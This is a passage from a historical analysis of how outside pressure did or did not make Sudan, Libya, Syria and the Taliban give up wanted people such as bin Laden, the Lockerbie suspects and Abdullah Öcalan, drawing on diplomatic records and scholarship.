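In August 1996 Erwa, by then Sudan's ambassador to the UN, told the Council that no state had accused any of the people Sudan had expelled, and that none of them ought to face trial in any country. This is hard to reconcile with his later account of a secret offer, although a diplomat defending his government in public might well have kept such an offer to himself.

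The Commission's finding seems right on this evidence. But even a genuine offer to hand over bin Laden would have been hard to act on, because he had not been charged. Pressure can make a host state willing to surrender someone, but this achieves nothing if no court is ready to try him.

### What changed in Sudan, and where the threat went

Whether the pressure worked depends on whether one looks at Sudan or at the people it had sheltered.

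| Group or person | What Sudan did | What happened to the threat |
|---|---|---|
| The Mubarak suspects | Surrendered none of them | Hamza resurfaced in Afghanistan; his organisation massacred 58 tourists at Luxor in Egypt in 1997 |
| Bin Laden | Expelled him | He lost money and businesses, then rebuilt his organisation in Afghanistan |
| Other foreign militants | Made many leave and tightened visa rules | They dispersed; Sudan's report to the Council did not say where they went |
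| Rebels attacking Uganda | Denied supporting them | The Lord's Resistance Army, which Uganda accused Sudan of arming, went on raiding |

The results in the first column are respectable for sanctions this mild, but those in the second are much worse. Outsiders had moved bin Laden from a government that was asking how to satisfy them to one they had little means of pressuring. Sudan had embassies, an airline, foreign creditors and neighbours whose goodwill it wanted. When the Taliban took over as his hosts, no state recognised them as a government, and they had few foreign ties to cut. In the decision rule, S, the host's loss from continued pressure, was therefore smaller in Afghanistan than in Sudan.

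Letting bin Laden stay in Sudan would not necessarily have been better. He might have planned the same attacks from Khartoum with help from officials who, if Ethiopia was right, had just helped to plan an assassination. Expulsion cost him a good deal of money, and it might have succeeded if there had been an organised effort to catch him on the way or while he was short of money. But the United States had asked only for his expulsion, and nobody had arranged what would happen after he left.

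UN sanctions on Sudan lasted five more years. By 2000 both Egypt and Ethiopia wanted them lifted. Egypt had repaired its relations with Khartoum, and Ethiopia, which had been at war with Eritrea since 1998, had reason to want better relations with neighbouring Sudan. Sudan had also begun to cooperate with American counter-terrorism officials. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council voted fourteen to none to lift the sanctions, although Sudan had still not surrendered any of the three suspects. The United States abstained.

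## The bargain that brought the Lockerbie suspects to trial, 1997–2003

At the start of 1997 Britain and the United States still insisted that Libya deliver Megrahi and Fhimah to a Scottish or American court. They dropped their demand about the location as other states were losing patience with the sanctions they had to enforce. Libya then gave up both men, who arrived in the Netherlands in April 1999 to stand trial before Scottish judges.

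### The coalition weakens

The United States had already angered Europe with the 1996 Iran and Libya Sanctions Act, which threatened to penalise foreign investors. The State Department lawyer Jonathan Schwartz notes in *Dealing with a “Rogue State”* (2007) that the bill at first covered only Iran and that the Senate added Libya without debate. European complaints were hard for the United States to answer because American law penalises firms that cooperate with a similar measure, the Arab League's boycott of companies dealing with Israel.

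The European Union's refusal to comply did not breach the UN sanctions, because the Security Council had not banned investment in Libyan oil. But a State Department official later told the Senate that there had been little support for tightening the UN sanctions either, or even for keeping them.

Libya concentrated on the flight ban, which it could break publicly with a single aircraft. On 19 April 1995, a Libyan plane took pilgrims to Mecca through Egyptian airspace, as Yehudit Ronen recounts for the Middle East Forum. Egypt then persuaded the Council's sanctions committee to let Egyptian aircraft carry Libyan pilgrims, and the United States agreed. A year later Libya sent its own plane again, and the UN did not respond. In May 1997 Qaddafi took four airliners to Niger and Nigeria.

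Libya was also finding support for a compromise over the trial. The political scientist Ian Hurd recounts in *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (2005) that Libya took out full-page newspaper advertisements in December 1994 for its proposal for a Scottish court in The Hague. Britain and the United States dismissed the idea, but the Arab League took it up in May 1996.

The most serious defection came in June 1998, when African heads of state met in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. In the Organization of African Unity's *The Crisis Between the Great Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (1998), they decided to abandon the sanctions in two stages. Members would immediately ignore any that interfered with religious duties, humanitarian emergencies or OAU business. From September they would ignore all of them, including the arms embargo, unless Britain and the United States had agreed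 by the July sanctions review to a trial in a neutral country.

The African leaders' legal case was weak. They cited Charter articles under which a party to a dispute must abstain from voting on its peaceful settlement, and under which legal disputes should generally go to the International Court of Justice. But the abstention rule does not apply to Chapter VII decisions such as resolutions 748 and 883, which bind all members. The leaders had a stronger argument about the losses the sanctions had caused their own countries, for which the Charter provides only consultation.

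The OAU also demanded a neutral trial "pursuant to" the International Court's ruling of February 1998, but the Court had decided only that it could hear Libya's case. Ronen makes a similar mistake when she writes that the judges found Libya entitled to request a trial in a third country. Qaddafi's son Saif later wrote that the ruling had been particularly helpful in winning African and Arab support, probably because it looked like a victory on the merits.

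MEES's *Libya Urges Arabs To Defy Embargo* (1998) reported that three African presidents had flown directly to Libya, among them Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, who arrived on 20 July, reportedly without UN permission. Hosni Mubarak of Egypt also visited in July, with permission, but Libya called his trip a violation anyway. In September aircraft from Sudan, Chad, Niger, Mali and the Central African Republic arrived for the anniversary of the Libyan revolution, and one from the Gambia followed a few days later.

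The OAU's deadline, the July flights and the reported arrival of two Italian planes in April better explain why Britain and the United States changed their position than the September flights, which came too late. The two governments had made their offer on 24 August and had already admitted in July that they might accept a trial in a third country.

### Due process as an argument against the sanctions

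Hurd attributes much of this erosion to how Libya argued its case. Britain, France and the United States had told the Council that terrorism threatened international peace, that the sanctions were a lawful and proportionate response, and that Libya was defying the international community. Libya claimed to be defending the same principles against the states that had invoked them, rather than dismissing the Council as a Western instrument.

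Libya objected that the Council had punished it before any court had found anyone guilty. It complained that its accusers had shown it no evidence while demanding documents and witnesses from it. It also offered to deliver the suspects to the UN Development Programme's office in Tripoli, to the Secretary-General or to the International Court. None of this met the Council's demands, but it made Libya look more willing to negotiate.

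Every 120 days, when the Council reviewed the sanctions, Libya submitted a report on their injustice, the damage they did and the respected people who had criticised them. It publicised other states' violations but hid its own smuggling. The smuggling may have been more useful materially, but exposure would have damaged Libya's claim to be a law-abiding victim.

According to Hurd, these arguments gave governments that already sympathised with Libya a respectable reason to break the sanctions. Britain and the United States then had to choose between keeping the sanctions and protecting the Council's authority, because states that openly ignored one binding resolution might ignore others. Canada's ambassador warned the Council in 1998 that leadership needed "followership". Kofi Annan, Secretary-General from 1997, later said the sanctions would have lost all legitimacy if nobody had found a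 way forward.

States may also simply tire of enforcing any sanctions that go on long enough. Hurd agrees that the growing difficulty of holding the coalition together was decisive, but argues that Libya's use of legal principles made this harder. The OAU's decision supports his argument, since it cites particular articles of the Charter.

But Libya had also reportedly paid the Gambia's overdue UN contributions before the Gambian flight. Takeyh, writing for the Washington Institute, says it used economic incentives as well as anti-American feeling to win over developing countries. It is hard to know how many governments would have abandoned the sanctions because of the arguments alone.

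The flights brought Libya little practical benefit, and Hurd found no evidence that they carried significant amounts of banned goods. However, they reduced the chance that the pressure from sanctions would hold, which is q in the decision rule. This alone would have made Libya less likely to surrender the men, but it also made Britain and the United States willing to improve the terms.

### The offer of August 1998

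On 24 August 1998 the British and American governments told Annan in a letter that they would accept a trial before a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. Three days later the Council, again acting under Chapter VII, unanimously approved the plan in resolution 1192.

The court would sit at Camp Zeist, a disused American military base. Britain had to change Scottish procedure so that three judges could hear the case abroad without a jury and five could hear an appeal. The Netherlands wanted an agreement with Britain on the court's powers and immunities, which the two governments signed on 18 September. It also wanted a binding Council resolution so that nobody could use the Dutch courts to interfere with the trial. Dutch authorities would take custody of the men on arrival and hand them to the Scottish court under an existing extradition agreement with Britain.

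The table shows what each term did for the two sides. Some entries are inferences from what each side had said it feared.

| Term | For Britain and the United States | For Libya |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish judges and law | The country where the bombing happened would still try the case | Libya had proposed Scottish judges itself |
| Seat in the Netherlands | They avoided an international court whose judges might be less predictable | The men would not stand trial on British or American soil |
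| No jury | Publicity was less likely to undermine the trial | It met the complaint that a Scottish jury would be prejudiced |
| No trial in an American court | They avoided foreign objections to the death penalty | The men could not face execution |
| Transfer by the UN | They did not need an extradition treaty with Libya | Libya could say that it had extradited nobody |
| Suspension on arrival | They could still veto the lifting of sanctions | Relief would begin at once |

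Suspending the sanctions addressed Libya's fear that the United States would block any relief even if Libya complied. Annan expected the Security Council's part in the suspension to be "more or less automatic". Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, wanted to keep a "cloud over Libya" until it met the remaining demands, and the threat of a veto on permanently lifting the sanctions allowed her to do so.

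The Council had said it would reimpose the sanctions after 90 days if Libya had not met those demands. Libya took more than three years, but the Council never reimposed them. Once airlines were flying to Tripoli again, it would probably have been very difficult to persuade other governments to stop the flights. So in practice, Libya got most of the benefit of having the sanctions lifted as soon as it handed over the men.

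### Libya hesitates and mediators step in

Although the plan closely resembled Libya's own proposal, Libya did not accept it at once. IPS's *UN Praises Handover of Lockerbie Suspects* (1999) quotes Libya's UN ambassador, Abuzed Omar Dorda, who called the plan "honey with a dose of poison". He complained that it lacked adequate safeguards for a fair trial.

Qaddafi's reaction makes it less likely that Britain and the United States could have got the same deal in 1994. He may have found the proposal most attractive when he was confident that they would reject it. In September 1993 he had said he would accept a trial in Scotland if the sanctions ended the moment he handed over the men, but the Libyan state press soon withdrew the offer. Still, Libya may have been sincere about the venue. A general proposal leaves out details that matter a great deal to the state sheltering the suspects, such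 as who may question them.

Hans Corell, the UN's Legal Counsel, began talks with a Libyan delegation in the autumn of 1998 and carried questions and answers between the governments. By mid-November he had a team ready to collect the suspects. In December Annan went to Libya to see Qaddafi but returned without the suspects.

Two days after that visit, Annan asked President Nelson Mandela of South Africa and Crown Prince Abdullah of Saudi Arabia to help, according to a press conference transcript from the United Nations (1999). Libya had supported Mandela's African National Congress against apartheid, so Qaddafi had more reason to trust him than to trust Clinton. Prince Bandar bin Sultan, the Saudi ambassador in Washington, could take Libyan concerns directly to American officials. In mid-February 1999, Saudi officials based in Washington told Annan that they had resolved "all outstanding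 issues", according to a news report reproduced by Global Policy Forum (1999).

Egypt's part in the final talks is less clear. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mubarak had intervened personally (*U.S.-Libya Deal Designed as Message to Rogue States on Redemption*). Egypt had also arranged the 1995 compromise over pilgrims, so it had experience finding terms that Libya and the sanctions committee could both accept.

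The same officials said that Washington had assured Qaddafi it would not use the trial to destabilise his regime. He had little reason to believe that promise from the United States alone, but Mandela and the Saudis also had reputations to lose if it proved false. Yielding to Mandela was probably also less humiliating than yielding to Clinton. In the decision rule, involving Mandela and the Saudis would have raised r, the chance of getting the promised reward, and lowered L, the loss from being seen to give way.

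The negotiators tried to avoid the appearance of an ultimatum. In late February, after press reports that the Council had given Libya 30 days to respond, Dorda complained to Annan. Annan denied giving an ultimatum and said he had discussed only "a reasonable period" with the Council, according to a Reuters report reproduced by Global Policy Forum. On 19 March Libya promised in writing to hand over the suspects by 6 April (Leopold, *UN Welcomes Formal Letter On*, 1999). After meeting Mandela in Tripoli that month, Qaddafi said nobody could doubt the judgment of a Scottish court.

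### Annan's letter of 17 February 1999

Annan set out the mediators' understanding with Qaddafi in a letter to him on 17 February. Corell's office drafted an annex using information from the governments involved. At a press briefing summarised by the United Nations (2000), Corell said the annex dealt with protecting the suspects. Annan wrote in the letter that Britain and the United States had reviewed the annex and shared the understanding in it.

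Two assurances in the annex caused most of the later trouble. The first was that there was "no intention to interview" the two men (quoted in MEES, *UN Releases Annan Letter Concerning Lockerbie Trial*, 2000), which presumably referred to questioning by police or intelligence officers outside the courtroom. The second was that they would "not be used to undermine the Libyan regime".

On the day of the handover, a reporter asked Annan about the families' concern that he had assured Libya in a letter that the trial would not implicate the regime. He replied that he had sent no letter saying that. His answer was defensible on a narrow reading, because the letter promised only that the two men would not be used against the government, which did not rule out evidence implicating it. But the answer was misleading, and the letter's text stayed secret for another sixteen months.

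Annan had told Qaddafi that he intended to report the understanding to the Security Council. He did not do so because, according to Corell, other things came up. The British and American governments published the letter in August 2000, after the suspects' lawyers asked for it.

In *On the Eve of the Trial*, the bereaved families' group Victims of Pan Am Flight 103 accused the Clinton administration of accepting a secret deal that absolved Qaddafi. Hurd also believes Libya won a written assurance that the investigation would stop at the two suspects, and Ronen writes that Libya obtained a trial limited to their personal roles.

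The wording does not go quite that far. The same paragraph included a promise of "no deviation from Scottish law", and Annan's spokesman, Fred Eckhard, said the trial would go wherever the evidence led. Schwartz thinks the sentence about undermining the regime was probably a response to Libya's professed fear that someone would pressure or induce the men to falsely implicate other officials.

The assurance that the suspects would not be interviewed may have mattered more than the one about the regime. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that Qaddafi was holding out mainly because he feared what the suspects might reveal. If they were right, the promise met his main concern, and Washington gave up some of what it had hoped to learn from the men.

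The families' charge therefore overstates what happened at the trial, but it is more plausible for the investigation. It is unclear how much the investigators lost, since Megrahi always said he was innocent and might have told them nothing. When reporters asked Corell whether the deal would have been possible without the sentence about undermining the regime, he said he could not answer.

### The trial at Camp Zeist

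The UN had planned to collect the suspects discreetly, but Libya invited many governments to watch. On 5 April 1999 Corell flew with the men from Tripoli to the Netherlands on an Italian government plane with UN markings. Libya maintained that they had gone with him voluntarily. That same day, the Council's president announced that the conditions for suspending the sanctions had been met.

The trial opened on 3 May 2000. Nobody had seen either defendant plant the bomb, so the prosecution relied on circumstantial evidence. On 31 January 2001 the judges convicted Megrahi of murder and acquitted Fhimah. They also inferred that the plot was of Libyan origin, so Annan's letter had not kept the Libyan state out of the judgment. They did not establish who had given the orders.

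If the court had acquitted both suspects, Britain and the United States would have been in an awkward position, because the Council would already have suspended the sanctions and Annan had expected Libya to pay compensation only if the court convicted.

The argument about the evidence continued after the conviction. Hans Köchler, one of five observers Annan had appointed, criticised both the trial and Megrahi's unsuccessful appeal. In 2007 the Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission authorised another appeal. Megrahi abandoned it in 2009, shortly before Scotland released him because he had terminal cancer. Investigators later identified a third Libyan suspect, Abu Agela Masud.

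### Compensation and resolution 1506

The families had meanwhile sued Libya in the United States. American courts at first dismissed their claims because foreign states had immunity. In 1996 Congress removed that immunity for aircraft sabotage by countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, and allowed successful claimants to seize those countries' commercial assets. The lawsuits then put separate pressure on Libya that the Security Council could not suspend.

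In August 2003 Libya arranged to deposit $2.7 billion, or $10 million for each of the 270 dead, in an account at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland. The settlement linked payment to the lifting of sanctions, so relatives who had pressed Washington to be tough on Libya now stood to gain financially from a softer policy.

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2003) cited the settlement as one reason for not opposing the end of UN sanctions. Some relatives still objected. Fox News quoted Daniel Cohen, whose daughter Theodora died in the bombing, as saying that the United States should have no relationship with Qaddafi's regime.

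In a letter to the Security Council on 15 August, reproduced in *Moves towards normalization of relations between Libya and UK, US* (2015), Libya wrote that it "accepts responsibility for the actions of its officials". The wording closely followed the 1991 demand, but Libya did not say what the officials had done or who had instructed them. Britain and the United States had also wanted full disclosure, but Libya promised only to cooperate with further requests for information.

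The Council lifted the sanctions on 12 September 2003 in resolution 1506. The United States abstained, kept its own sanctions and left Libya on its terrorism list. It removed Libya from the list in 2006, after Libya had also given up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Historians still disagree about why Qaddafi changed course.

### France tries its suspects in their absence

France had asked for less over the bombing of UTA flight 772. It wanted Libya to cooperate with its examining magistrate but did not press for the transfer of the six suspects, so a French court could convict them in March 1999 without Libya handing anyone over.

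The French trial had one advantage over the Lockerbie arrangement, which was that the six men convicted included Qaddafi's brother-in-law. Nobody so close to Qaddafi stood trial at Camp Zeist. France did not need Qaddafi to surrender anyone, so it had less reason to reassure him about where the case might lead. But none of the six went to prison in France, whereas Megrahi spent more than eight years in Scottish prisons.

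France also settled for much less money at first. Libya paid about $35 million under the French judgments, and France told the UN that its demands had been met. The size of the Lockerbie settlement made that position hard to defend at home, and in 2003 France demanded more money before it would let the Council lift the sanctions. In January 2004 a foundation run by one of Qaddafi's sons agreed to pay $1 million for each person killed. The families of the seven American passengers turned the offer down and continued to sue Libya in the United States.

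## Turkey's threat of war and Syria's expulsion of Abdullah Öcalan, 1998–1999

In the autumn of 1998, Turkey got Syria to expel Abdullah Öcalan in about three weeks, without sanctions or Security Council action. Öcalan led the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a Kurdish separatist group that had been fighting the Turkish state since 1984, and he had run the war from Damascus for most of that time. The Turkish government estimated in November 1997 that more than 35,000 people had died.

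### Why Syria kept him and denied it

Öcalan left Turkey shortly before the 1980 military coup. Most accounts place him in Syria from about that time, though Al Majalla's *The story behind Abdullah Öcalan’s high-profile exit from Syria* dates his arrival to 1985. His men trained in Palestinian camps in Syria and Syrian-controlled parts of Lebanon.

Syria's main quarrel with Turkey was over water. Turkey controls the sources of the Euphrates and was building a network of dams that Syria feared would leave it with less and dirtier water. Syria also claimed the Turkish province of Hatay, which France had separated from Syria in 1938 while ruling the country. In the 1980s, Syria also worried about the Muslim Brotherhood, which it believed Turkey was backing. According to Al Majalla, which obtained the papers of Abdulhalim Khaddam, then Syria's vice-president, the government never considered Öcalan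 an ally and wanted to use him to bargain for water and an end to Turkish support for the Brotherhood.

Syria always denied that Öcalan was in the country. The denial gave it a reason not to extradite him and made it harder for Turkey to justify an attack. But his presence was poorly hidden. In early October 1998 the Turkish ambassador gave the Syrian foreign ministry the dates on which a British member of parliament, a British lord and a group of Italian communists had met him in Damascus that summer.

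In 1987 Turkey guaranteed Syria a flow of 500 cubic metres of Euphrates water per second in return for promises on terrorism. Alan Makovsky, writing for the Washington Institute in early 1999, notes that Turkey kept up the flow with rare exceptions, even though Syria went on supporting the PKK. Syria was already receiving the reward (B in the decision rule), so the reward gave it no reason to expel anyone.

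The two countries signed further agreements in 1992 and 1993. After the second, Turkey's chief negotiator claimed that Syria would extradite Öcalan if it caught him. After each agreement, Syrian support for the PKK fell for a while and then recovered. In 1996 Turkey warned Syria that it might act in self-defence. There were also border skirmishes that year, and a series of bombings in Syrian cities that the Washington Institute describes as purportedly the work of Turkish intelligence. Khaddam wrote that he persuaded Öcalan to leave in July 1996 but that Öcalan stayed, and Syria let the matter drop.

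### Three weeks in September and October

In a speech near the Syrian border on 16 September 1998, the commander of Turkey's land forces, General Atilla Ateş, warned Syria that Turkey's patience was running out. Around the beginning of October the chief of staff, Hüseyin Kıvrıkoğlu, spoke of an "undeclared war". President Süleyman Demirel claimed a right to retaliate, and Prime Minister Mesut Yılmaz reportedly said the army was "awaiting orders" to attack, according to an account published by the Hoover Institution. Newspapers reported that 10,000 more troops had gone to the border, but nobody confirmed it. Syria did not reinforce its side.

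President Hafez al-Assad was with Khaddam when he received Demirel's threat on 1 October. Khaddam concluded that Turkey had prepared the threat with Israel and the United States to force Syria into a peace settlement with Israel. Assad did not want to act hastily, because Syria might then appear to be giving in.

President Mubarak of Egypt visited Damascus on 4 October and then Ankara. His warning that the Arab states would side with Syria did not impress the Turks. Demirel told him that Syria had to take some step that would allow the Turkish army to stand down, and asked for a public statement condemning the PKK. Assad refused, but agreed that his foreign minister, Farouk al-Sharaa, would go to Cairo and answer a journalist's question by saying that Syria was ready to discuss Turkey's security concerns.

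Syria had probably decided to expel Öcalan before Mubarak returned from Ankara on 6 October. The evening before, Sharaa had visited Khaddam at home, and Khaddam had said that Öcalan should go. The American and British embassies were also warning Syria that the danger was serious.

Khaddam met Öcalan on the evening of 6 October in the office of General Adnan Badr al-Hassan, the head of political security. He asked Öcalan, as one political leader to another, how they could take away Turkey's pretext for war, but gave him no order. Öcalan suggested going to Greece, Cyprus or Iraq and asked Syria to help through its diplomatic contacts. Khaddam replied that Syria could not, because it kept announcing that Öcalan was not in the country.

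Khaddam's own papers are the fullest account of these days, but he broke with the Assad family in 2005 and had reason to appear humane and far-sighted. His papers date Öcalan's departure for Greece to 8 October, while other sources, including North Press Agency's *On the model of 1998 version, Putin proposes new Adana agreement*, give 9 October.

The Egyptian and Iranian foreign ministers then carried messages between Ankara and Damascus to arrange talks. Outsiders were still unsure about the expulsion on 17 October, when Makovsky and Eisenstadt (1998), in *Turkish-Syrian Relations*, mentioned only unconfirmed reports that Syria was willing to expel Öcalan. They thought Turkish military action would remain a distinct possibility.

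### The Adana agreement

The delegations met on 19 and 20 October in Adana, in southern Turkey. Turkey had insisted that they discuss only security, which kept water off the agenda. When the Syrians walked in on the first day, all the Turkish delegates but one stayed in their seats.

Turkey originally asked for Öcalan's extradition and reserved the right to demand compensation for lives and property, but the agreement gave it neither. The annex listing Turkey's demands is included in the text in the Turkish Foreign Ministry's *We will carefully monitor the implementation by Syria of their commitments* (1998). Makovsky had not seen the annex, but he guessed correctly that Turkey had asked for extradition.

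Syria declared that Öcalan was not in the country and would not be allowed back, that the PKK's camps had stopped operating, and that it had put many PKK members on trial. It recognised the PKK as a terrorist organisation and promised to prevent the group from training, trading, spreading propaganda, obtaining weapons or money, or crossing Syria to reach other countries.

The provisions for checking all this were thinner:

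- The two countries would set up a direct telephone line between senior security officials.
- Each would post two special representatives to its embassy in the other.
- They would discuss the PKK jointly with Lebanon, where the group had camps, if Lebanon agreed.
- Turkey proposed a system for monitoring compliance, but the Syrian delegation promised only to refer it to Damascus.

The agreement gave nobody the right to inspect camps. Al Majalla has since reported talks about extending Turkey's rights under the agreement to send troops into northern Syria, but the published minutes contain no such rights.

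Makovsky doubted that the agreement would last. Syria had made almost all the same promises before, and Hassan, who signed for Syria, had also signed the 1993 agreement. A month later Turkish officials were reportedly unhappy that Syria was moving slowly, particularly on monitoring, although Syria had reportedly sent 300 to 400 PKK fighters to northern Iraq.

On 23 February 1999 a Turkish delegation in Damascus said it was satisfied. It still asked about American-made Stinger anti-aircraft missiles that the PKK was supposedly hiding in Qamishli, in north-eastern Syria, and Hassan replied that there were none. Turkish agents had already captured Öcalan by then, so Turkey had less reason to pursue the question. Relations between Turkey and Syria stayed good until 2011, much longer than Makovsky had thought likely.

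### Why Syria gave way

The threat of war clearly influenced Syria's decision. Khaddam wrote that Syria would not endanger itself for one person or party, and would take such risks only for its own central causes. Turkey had also crossed borders before to fight the PKK. The US Department of Defense (2025) lists three large Turkish operations in Iraq in 1995 and 1997. Even if the reports of 10,000 extra troops were false, Assad had good reason to take the threat seriously.

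Turkey was also much stronger, with about 200 F-16 fighters against some 40 modern Syrian combat aircraft, and an army twice the size of Syria's. Syria had lost its supply of cheap Soviet weapons. But the gap had been growing for years, so it does not explain why Syria gave way in 1998 and not in 1996. Turkey cared far more about the PKK than Syria did, and the German Marshall Fund's *Understanding Turkey’s Coercive Diplomacy* argues that a state's willingness to use such threats depends more on the balance of resolve than on material power.

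The effect of Turkey's cooperation with Israel is harder to judge. The two countries had signed a military agreement in 1996, and most of Syria's army was in Lebanon or on the Golan Heights, facing Israel. Israel publicly distanced itself from the crisis and slightly lowered its military profile on the Syrian border, but Assad could not be sure Israel would stay out of a war.

Khaddam told Öcalan that Turkey, Israel and the United States were plotting to bring down the Syrian government. He still saw a reason to comply with Turkey's demand, because if Öcalan was only a pretext, expelling him would make an attack harder to justify and help Syria win Arab support.

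Turkey also made it fairly easy for Syria to comply. Its ambassador told Syria to hand Öcalan over "or kick him out", and said Turkey would handle the rest. Expulsion was much less humiliating than extradition, and Syria did not have to give up its claims to Hatay or to more water. Al-Monitor (2013) credits Turkey with leaving Assad a graceful exit and a chance to restore normal relations.

Finally, Öcalan had become less valuable to Syria even before the threats. Khaddam had tried to move him in 1996, and Hassan had discussed his leaving for northern Iraq about three months before the crisis. The PKK had declared a ceasefire from 1 September, and fourteen years of fighting had not stopped Turkey's dams. But Syria kept him until Turkey threatened war, so his reduced value alone does not explain the expulsion.

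The most plausible explanation is that the threat forced Assad to decide and that he had little to lose by complying. It also helped that Syria's security services could close the camps and put Öcalan on a plane. Pearlman and Atzili, who have studied how states coerce the hosts of armed groups, argue that such pressure works only if the host government is strong.

### Why Libya took longer

Libya held out for seven years under sanctions that worked slowly and spared its oil exports, whereas Syria risked losing its main resources within days. Khaddam told Öcalan that strikes on the oil installations would paralyse the country and that an attack on the wheat farms would leave people hungry. Turkey could also carry out its threat without other governments, so Syria could not hope that a coalition would weaken over time.

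Turkey's demand was also very different from the one made of Libya, which had to send two of its own citizens to a court where they might incriminate the government. Syria only had to make Öcalan, a foreigner, leave. A trial in Turkey might have revealed a good deal about his dealings with Syrian intelligence, and it is unclear whether Assad would have given way so quickly if Turkey had insisted on extradition.

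Syria expelled Öcalan three weeks after Turkey began threatening war, but Turkey had been extracting promises from Syria since 1987, so the difference in speed from the Libyan case partly depends on when one starts counting. Turkey also took a risk that the states imposing sanctions on Libya did not, because it would have had to invade or back down in public if Assad had refused.

### Four months without a host

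Öcalan soon left Greece, which was about to arrest him. Greece and Turkey had come close to war over an uninhabited islet in 1996, and the Greek government did not want another crisis. But many Greeks sympathised with the Kurds, so handing him to Turkey would have been very unpopular. His organisation then got him to Russia.

The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, voted in favour of asylum for Öcalan, but the government refused. Makovsky attributes the refusal to Turkey's importance as a trading partner and its possible influence on Russia's Muslims. The United States also pressed Moscow to make Öcalan leave.

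Öcalan flew to Rome on 12 November, and the Italian police arrested him. Italy could not lawfully extradite him because Turkey still had the death penalty, and Turks responded to its refusal by boycotting Italian goods. Germany had its own warrant for him but did not request him, fearing violence between Turks and Kurds living in Germany, and no other country would take him. For a time, forcing him out of Syria looked like a mistake. In an unscientific poll on a Turkish newspaper's website, two-thirds of respondents said Turkey had been better off with Öcalan fighting from Syria than campaigning in the West.

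Öcalan left Italy in January 1999, passed through Russia and Greece again, and in early February reached Kenya, where he stayed at the Greek ambassador's residence in Nairobi. On 15 February he left for the airport, expecting to fly to the Netherlands. Turkish agents seized him and took him to Turkey. American intelligence reportedly helped find him, and Kenya's role is disputed. Three Greek ministers resigned afterwards.

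Unlike bin Laden after Sudan expelled him, Öcalan found no new protector, largely because Turkey and the United States pressed each government that received him, and those governments had a lot to lose by quarrelling with the two countries.

### The PKK after Öcalan

In June 1999 a Turkish court sentenced Öcalan to death. Turkey commuted the sentence to life imprisonment in 2002, after abolishing the peacetime death penalty. From prison he told the PKK to stop fighting and withdraw from Turkey, and it largely did so until 2004, when it resumed the war from northern Iraq. Talks with the government between 2013 and 2015 failed.

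The PKK's Syrian wing also recovered. After civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, Damascus supported it again, and Washington later did too. *Costly Incrementalism* (Outzen, 2024) describes American policy as moving over four decades from backing Turkey's campaign against the PKK to supporting the PKK in Syria.

Öcalan kept his authority over the PKK throughout. In October 2024 Devlet Bahçeli, a nationalist ally of President Erdoğan, called on him to ask the group to dissolve, according to KurdPress' *Two years after Bahçeli's call*. Öcalan made the request in February 2025. The PKK held a congress in May and announced on 12 May that it had dissolved itself and ended its armed struggle. Thirty members later burned their weapons at a ceremony.

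On 10 August 2026, the Turkish parliament voted 468 to 88 to pass a law on PKK disarmament. Lower-ranking PKK members who have not taken part in killings or other serious crimes may return from Iraq, but the law excludes Öcalan and other senior leaders, according to Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026). The law defers prosecution of eligible offences for five or ten years, depending on the maximum sentence.

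None of this can begin until the security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist in practice and surrendered all its weapons, and Turkey's National Security Council then confirms the finding (Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament*, 2026). In November the PKK said it had evacuated more than ten caves and military positions near the border (KurdPress' *Will Turkey approve the disarmament of the PKK?*). The council met on 26 November and noted concrete progress but did not confirm disarmament. The law gives it no deadline (Bianet's *MGK "teyit, tespit" yapmadı, bildiri her zamanki gibi*).

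## The Taliban's refusal to surrender bin Laden, 1998–2001

The Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001, refused to surrender Osama bin Laden despite three years of American, Saudi and UN pressure, whereas Syria had expelled Öcalan three weeks after Turkey began threatening war. The American government asked the Taliban to expel bin Laden more than thirty times, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Pressed Taliban to Expel Usama bin Laden Over 30 Times* (2004), but only three of those requests came in 2001.

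The Taliban began in 1994 as a movement of religious students, many from seminaries in Pakistan, who wanted to end the civil war and banditry that followed the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. They captured Kabul in September 1996 but never took the whole country. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised them as its government. Their leader, Mullah Mohammed Omar, ruled from the southern city of Kandahar and refused to meet non-Muslims.

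### What bin Laden and the Taliban gave each other

The Taliban inherited bin Laden when they captured Jalalabad. *The Taliban File Part IV* (Elias, 2004) notes that a local council there had supported his return to Afghanistan.

The Taliban gave bin Laden a home, land for training camps and protection from arrest. He gave them $10 million to $20 million a year, by later American estimates, and supplied Arab volunteers to fight the Northern Alliance, the group of factions that still held the north-east. On 9 September 2001 two of his men posing as journalists killed the alliance's commander, Ahmad Shah Masoud, which probably helped the Taliban more than the money did.

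Taliban envoys also described sheltering bin Laden as a duty, telling American diplomats that expelling a man who had sought sanctuary was against their culture. At other meetings they said that Afghans would overthrow them if they expelled him, because the customs of the Pashtuns, the ethnic group of most Taliban, required them to give refuge. But the Taliban's envoy to the UN said that 80 percent of Taliban officials opposed keeping bin Laden and that very few Afghans wanted him there. These claims are hard to reconcile unless bin Laden's few supporters included the people Omar most depended on.

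In 1997, according to the Long War Journal (2012), a Taliban official told American diplomats that bin Laden could stay only if he avoided terrorism against the West and Saudi Arabia. Wakil Ahmed Muttawakil, a close aide to Omar and later foreign minister, said the regime had put bin Laden in Kandahar "to control him better" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Taliban Regime Pressed bin Laden on anti-U.S. Terror*, 2010).

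Bin Laden openly broke these terms. In February 1998 he and four others declared that every Muslim had a duty to kill Americans anywhere in the world, as the 9/11 Commission's *The Foundation of the New Terrorism* recounts. Late that year the Taliban let him give an interview, supposedly so that he could renounce terrorism, but he repeated the call to kill Americans and claimed a right to use weapons of mass destruction. This gave Omar a respectable reason to send him away. A Taliban envoy admitted that bin Laden had tricked them but said he was still their guest.

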